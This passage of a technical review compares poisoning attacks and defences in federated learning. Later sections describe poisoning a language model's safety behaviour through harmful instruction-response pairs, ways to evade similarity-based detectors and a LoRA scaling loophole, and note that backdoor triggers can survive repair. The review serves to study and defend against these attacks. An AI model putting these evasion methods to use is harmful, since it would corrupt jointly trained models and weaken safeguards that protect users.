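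Honest gradients increasingly oppose a constant push as the model moves, so the model eventually settles. Suppose 20% of clients push with length 1 in a direction in which the loss has curvature κ, and the others send plain gradients. The push and the honest gradients balance when the model has moved 1/(4κ), which raises the loss by 1/(32κ). At κ = 0.1, the increase is 0.31. At κ = 0.01, it is 3.1, but the model approaches this point ten times more slowly, over more than 1,000 rounds at a learning rate of 0.1. A patient attacker can therefore do the most harm in the directions where the loss is flattest, and a short experiment may end before that harm appears.

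### Attackers who never communicate

Coordinating thousands of compromised phones is difficult, and the traffic between them may reveal the attack. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) therefore considers attackers who share a goal but exchange no messages. Each attacker works from its own data and the global models it has received, and shifts its local model by an amount similar to the normal change between rounds.

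The attackers may still push in nearly the same direction. Under the paper's definition, each attacker computes its shift from its own local model, and these models are all close to the global model they started from. In the stronger version of the attack, the shift points in exactly the opposite direction to the local model. If this explanation is right, the poisoned updates should have a strongly negative cosine with the global model. CosDefense and AlignIns flag unusual cosines of either sign, but the experiments did not include either defense.

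The tests used six datasets, with 20% of clients malicious. The table gives the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, in percentage points. The results for XFED are for the stronger of its two versions.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | *A Little Is Enough* | PoisonedFL | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.5% | 38.9 | 62.4 | 76.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 38.6 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| MultiKrum | 81.6% | 22.4 | 3.5 | 21.9 |
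| FoolsGold | 85.2% | 10.9 | 10.6 | 53.6 |
| FLAME | 84.3% | 62.2 | 8.9 | 67.5 |
| FLTrust | 80.2% | 8.7 | 6.1 | 8.8 |

Seven years after its publication, *A Little Is Enough* still defeats FLAME, which clusters updates by cosine similarity. XFED does slightly more damage to models defended by FLAME, without any communication between attackers. FoolsGold does poorly against XFED, which is surprising if the attackers push the model in similar directions, because FoolsGold looks for similar updates. But the honest clients' data had the same distribution, so their updates may have looked similar too.

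FLTrust lost less than 9 points under all three attacks, but its results vary. In the EnCAgg experiments, it lost 24 points under *A Little Is Enough* on the same dataset with half the share of attackers. This variation is a better reason for caution than the objection by Mouri and colleagues that a server with its own dataset violates a basic principle of federated learning. That principle concerns only clients' data.

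PoisonedFL did little against MultiKrum or FLTrust in Mouri and colleagues' tests, although Xie and colleagues report that it broke both defences. The number of rounds may explain part of the difference. Some of Mouri and colleagues' tests ran for only about 250 rounds, while Xie and colleagues' measurements on MNIST covered well over 1,000.

### Scoring a random subset of parameters

Wang and colleagues propose a simple defence against Faker. After all updates have arrived, the server picks some of the parameters at random and computes the score from those alone. Because the attacker has to send its update before the parameters are picked, it can't tune the update to the score.

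In the main experiment, the server scored about half the parameters, and the error returned to roughly its level without an attack. With 20 attackers on CIFAR-10, the error fell from 85% to 55% for FLTrust and from 90% to 52% for the length limit. In all 54 comparisons, the results matched those of a defence that tests each model on clean data to two decimal places. This would happen if both methods rejected every attacker and accepted the same honest clients.

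Sampling theory gives less reason for optimism. If an update's inner product with r comes equally from k parameters, scoring a random half and doubling the result typically changes it by a fraction of

1/√k

For k = 10, this is 32%, so an attacker who relies on a few parameters to look honest takes a real risk. For k = 10,000, it is 1%, so an update that passes the full test by a comfortable margin, with its agreement spread over many parameters, will almost always pass on a random half too. The paper's security analysis gives no detection rate. Its main experiment used Faker unchanged, but an attacker who expected random scoring could aim for a larger margin.

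Scoring or normalising each layer separately is better suited to defending against Faker, because the tested version of the attack treats one layer differently from the rest. In *A Robust and Efficient Federated Learning Algorithm against Adaptive Model Poisoning Attacks*, Yang, Gu and He propose FedDet, which rescales each layer of every client's model to the median length for that layer and then averages all clients. If an attacker has only multiplied a whole layer by a positive number, this rescaling undoes the change exactly.

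FedDet has no filter, so only its length limit restricts the harm an accepted update can do. With 20% of clients malicious, attackers who reverse a layer can change its average by up to 0.4 times the median length. This is tolerable if the server rescales updates, but the paper's formulas rescale the local models themselves, whose layers are usually much longer than the changes made in one round. The attackers could then move a layer by up to 40% of its entire length.

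### Checks over several rounds

PoisonedFL's constant direction evades FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time. But a server could look for that constancy, because honest updates vary more. Xie and colleagues tested a detector that compares the signs of a client's updates across rounds. They then adapted the attack to flip a small, random part of the signs each round, and they report that this made it only slightly less effective.

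The attacker does pay something for this disguise. If any two of its updates agree in a share a of their signs, and all parameters get pushes of equal size, the attack keeps only

√(2a − 1)

of its original push. Flipping a tenth of the signs gives an agreement of 82% and leaves 80% of the push. If honest clients agree with their own earlier updates in only 55% of signs, an attacker who wants to match them keeps 32%. A check over several rounds can therefore cut the harm by two thirds without catching anyone, provided that honest updates are nearly unrelated from round to round. When heterogeneous data make honest clients push consistently in their own directions, the attacker has less to hide.

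### Guarantees that need no detection

Some rules limit the damage without trying to identify attackers. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean come with proofs that a limited number of malicious clients can't move the model far. Xie and colleagues say PoisonedFL succeeds anyway because the proofs' assumptions often don't hold in practice and because a small change in the parameters can still cause many errors.

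FLCert can guarantee that a prediction will not change if the number of malicious clients is small enough. The server trains several global models, each with a different subset of clients, and the models vote on every input. Suppose 100 clients form 20 separate groups of five, and 15 of the 20 models classify an image as a cat while the other five classify it as a dog. Each malicious client can change at most one vote, however large or well disguised its update is. Four malicious clients could therefore reduce the majority to 11 against 9 but not overturn it, while five could produce a tie.

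With 20 malicious clients, every group could contain one, and the guarantee would offer no protection. Making the groups smaller reduces the number of votes each malicious client can influence, but each model then learns from less data. FLCert thus protects well against a few compromised clients but poorly against an attacker who can register many fake ones, which is the situation PoisonedFL assumes.

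### Harmful training data in language models

Several organisations can also fine-tune a large language model together through federated instruction tuning, in which each client trains the model on its own pairs of instructions and responses. Some of these pairs teach the model to be helpful, and others teach it to refuse harmful requests. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) studies malicious clients who train in the normal way, but on harmful instructions paired with responses that comply.

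In tests with four training datasets and three safety benchmarks, the attack reduced the model's safety rate by up to 70%. Six existing defences, including Krum, the median and FoolsGold, raised that rate by at most 4 percentage points.

Ye and colleagues explain that honest and malicious clients teach the model almost the same thing, which is to answer directly and in detail. In instruction tuning, most honest examples don't involve harmful requests, so only the ones with refusals contradict the malicious examples. With flipped labels in image classification, by contrast, a client that labels dogs as cats pushes the model in the opposite direction to clients that label the same kind of pictures correctly.

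Suppose the part of an update that trains the model to answer instructions has length 1, and every client shares it. A malicious client adds a part of length 0.3 that weakens refusals, and an honest client adds a part of length 0.5 for its own unusual subject. If both additions are at right angles to the shared part, the malicious update has a cosine of 0.96 with the shared direction, while the honest update has a cosine of 0.89. A server that ranked clients by cosine would therefore rank the malicious client higher. Whether a response is harmful depends on its meaning, and a change in subject matter can alter that meaning completely while leaving most of the update the same.

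A clean dataset helps only if it covers the behaviour the server wants to protect. If all the examples are ordinary questions, the reference vector contains little information about refusals. The server could compute a second gradient from harmful requests paired with refusals. An update's inner product with that gradient would predict whether the update makes refusals more or less likely, just as the ordinary inner product predicts the change in loss. Ye and colleagues didn't test such a score. It might also penalise honest clients whose data contain no refusals, since training a model to answer everything could weaken its refusals too.

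### Comparing groups of clients

The most recent defence for language models compares groups of clients instead of pairs. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, use LoRA, a method that leaves the original weight matrices alone and learns a correction to each, the product of two thin matrices B and A. Their server, in a method called HMP-GAE, works as follows:

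1. It groups each client with the clients whose updates are most similar. One client can belong to several groups. Mathematicians call such a structure a hypergraph.
2. It trains a small neural network to summarise each client's update, using information from the groups to which the client belongs, and to reconstruct the groups from these summaries.
3. It gives less weight to clients whose groups the network reconstructs poorly or whose summary has changed a lot since the previous round.

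The tests of HMP-GAE used five honest and two malicious clients and two small models, with about 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters. The models sorted news articles and questions by topic. Averaged over 50 rounds, HMP-GAE's accuracy was 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher than the best of MultiKrum, FoolsGold and FLTrust. The tables include no run without an attack, so it is unclear how much harm the attackers did.

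The weights are more informative. On the news articles, HMP-GAE reduced both attackers' weights to almost zero and kept all five honest clients. FLTrust's cosine weights for honest and malicious clients overlapped. FoolsGold suppressed the attackers but also excluded one honest client in most rounds.

These results come from sorting texts by topic, which doesn't involve harmful answers, so they don't show that HMP-GAE would stop the attack by Ye and colleagues. The groups also come from the updates alone, so if malicious updates are as similar to honest ones as honest ones are to each other, comparing them in groups adds no information about their content.

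HMP-GAE also computes its score from the product of B and A, but the server averages the two matrices separately. An attacker could therefore enlarge the combined correction without changing its score. For example, if B and A were single numbers, the pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) would both have the product 1 and get the same score, but their averages would be 5.5 and 0.55, whose product is about 3. The server could prevent this by averaging the products or limiting the length of each matrix.

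### Repairing the model afterwards

Ye and colleagues propose repairing the combined model and leaving the clients' updates alone. Before releasing the model, the server fine-tunes it for a few steps on ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers and harmful instructions paired with refusals. The examples can come from an existing dataset, another language model or the model being repaired. The fine-tuning raised the safety rate by up to 69 percentage points, in some cases to a higher rate than that of a model trained without attackers.

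The repair doesn't depend on how many clients were malicious or how well they disguised their updates, an advantage no similarity score has. However, the server has to know which behaviour to repair. Refusals are an obvious candidate, but a backdoor that responds only to an unknown trigger could survive because the server's examples wouldn't contain the trigger.
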